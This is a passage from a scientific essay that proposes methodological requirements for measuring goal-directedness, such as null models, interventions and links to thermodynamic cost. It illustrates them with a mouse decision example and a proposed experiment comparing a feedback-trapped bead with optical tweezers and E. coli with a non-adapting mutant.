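1. Researchers need a rule for drawing boundaries that they fix before calculating anything. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, shows what can happen otherwise. A demon opens a door between two chambers so that gas collects on the left. If we leave out the demon, 1,000 molecules lose 1,000 bits of entropy and the gas seems to want to shrink. If we include the demon's memory, which now holds those bits, the total entropy has not changed and the goal disappears. One possible rule is to draw the boundary at a link that an experimenter can cut while the parts on both sides keep working.

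2. They should declare the whole frame in advance, including the goal, the variables and the timescale, together with rules for changing it. Abel and colleagues leave open both the mathematics of frames and the principles for choosing between them. The rules would have to specify which results must stay the same in every frame and how to convert the others. They would also have to cover systems that acquire new variables, as a lineage of fish did when it evolved limbs. The John Templeton Foundation's *Pushing the boundaries* describes a project that asks how far anyone can model agents at all when their possibilities keep expanding.

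3. Claims about goals should rest on interventions, such as freezing a sensor, supplying a decoy or changing what an action does. *A Matter of Time* objects to attributions of agency that do not specify which interventions could support or refute them, and its own provisional signatures need the same treatment.

4. Every measurement needs a null model, a comparison system that lacks the goal. The two-state thermostat keeps its room at 19 or 20 °C, but that room never gets colder than 19 °C, so a heater that is always off would succeed too. A researcher who tested only the thermostat would give it credit for nothing.

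5. Laboratories need shared test systems. Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) proposes simple homeostatic circuits as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. The John Templeton Foundation's *Goal directed behavior and the origin of life* describes a plan to use an active droplet, a non-living drop that moves by itself, as a benchmark. Simulations can serve as well, and the ORIGO researchers have published their software. Even *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, recommends studying how it emerges in simulation.

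6. At least one measure of goal-directedness should have a proved link to a physical cost. Without one, the measure may be useful for describing behaviour, but it remains separate from the physics of the system.

7. Researchers should say beforehand which results would count as failure, for the programme as well as for a single experiment.

Existing measures come closest to the sixth requirement in very simple cases. Take a single decision between *n* options, where *S* is what the system senses and *A* is its action. If MacDermott and colleagues' model reproduces the system's choices exactly, their score is ln *n* − *H*(*A*|*S*), which splits into two parts:

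score = [ln *n* − *H*(*A*)] + *I*(*A*;*S*)

The part in brackets measures how strongly the system favours some actions regardless of what it senses. The rest of the score is the information the system uses. The mouse that finds its cheese 80% of the time goes left and right equally often, so the bracketed part is zero and its whole score of 0.19 nats is information. Its brain must hold at least this much information about the cheese when it chooses. By Landauer's bound, resetting this memory before the next trial releases at least 0.19*kT* of heat, or about 8 × 10⁻²² joules at body temperature.

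If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, its score rises to 0.69 nats, but it uses no information and this minimum falls to zero. The score as a whole therefore does not correspond to a fixed minimum. Comparing the mouse with one that makes each movement just as often but ignores the cheese would remove the bracketed term and leave the part that does. This argument covers only isolated decisions. A general result would be harder to prove when actions affect what a system senses next, as in Fiderer and colleagues' environments.

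### A bead and a bacterium

One experiment could meet several of these requirements at once. It would start with a plastic bead about a micrometre across, held in water by a feedback trap. A camera locates the bead, and a computer applies an electric field that pushes it back towards the centre. Without the feedback, collisions with water molecules would gradually carry the bead away.

Optical tweezers, in which a focused laser beam pulls the same bead directly towards the centre, provide a null model. If the experimenter matches the strength of the two traps, and the camera and computer are fast enough, the bead moves the same way in both. The two traps are a microscopic version of the two heated rooms. Sending a false image to the computer would displace the bead in the feedback trap but not in the tweezers.

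The second subject is *E. coli*. Its target would be the usual activity of its signalling pathway, which the pathway returns to after a rise in attractant. The null model is a mutant without the two enzymes that add and remove methyl groups. This mutant still responds to the attractant but does not adapt. Climbing a gradient would be a different goal with different null models, so the researchers would have to declare it as a separate frame.

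They would record three quantities in both systems.

Compensation is the share of a disturbance that the loop cancels. Suppose the trap returns the bead to the centre at a rate of 10 per second, and a current pushes it at 1 micrometre per second. After ten seconds, a free bead has drifted 10 micrometres and the trapped one is 0.1 micrometres off centre, so compensation is 99%. After one second, it is only 90%. Bacteria adapt much more slowly than the trap responds, so the frame has to specify when to compare the two systems, perhaps after the same number of recovery times.

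The second quantity is the information that flows through the loop. For this bead, Leighton and colleagues' bound requires at least 10 nats per second, whereas the tweezers need none. In the bacterium, information flows from the pathway's activity to the methyl groups on its receptors. These groups are hard to observe in a living cell, so researchers would have to use a model to infer them from the activity. This inference is probably the weakest part of the experiment.

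The third is dissipation in the loop. Methyl groups leave the receptors as methanol, so the rate at which a population of cells releases methanol gives the rate of turnover. Multiplying that rate by the free energy used per methyl group gives the power. For the bead, the dissipation is the electrical power used by the camera, the computer and the field. If these draw 40 watts, that is about 10²¹ times the minimum for erasing 10 nats a second. A less efficient computer would use more power without holding the bead any better.

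The researchers could then check whether the three quantities rank the systems in the same order, as the mercury and alcohol thermometers did. They could test the bead at three strengths of feedback and the bacteria at three levels of nutrients. Two unrelated rankings of these six conditions would match only once in 720 times, but theory already predicts that stronger feedback needs more information. If the order within each set of three is known in advance, only 20 overall rankings are possible, so agreement by luck would be fairly likely. Adding the active droplet under three conditions would raise the number of possible rankings to 1,680.

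Dissipation will probably rank systems differently from the other two measures. Lan and colleagues' bacteria adapted more slowly as they ran short of energy, but just as accurately, and electronics can waste any amount of power. If the rankings do differ, that would support Lee and McShea's view that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, and researchers should report them separately instead of adding them up. A ranking that changed with every reasonable choice of boundary and timescale would count against the whole programme, because the numbers would then depend on the researchers' choices and not on the bead or the bacterium.
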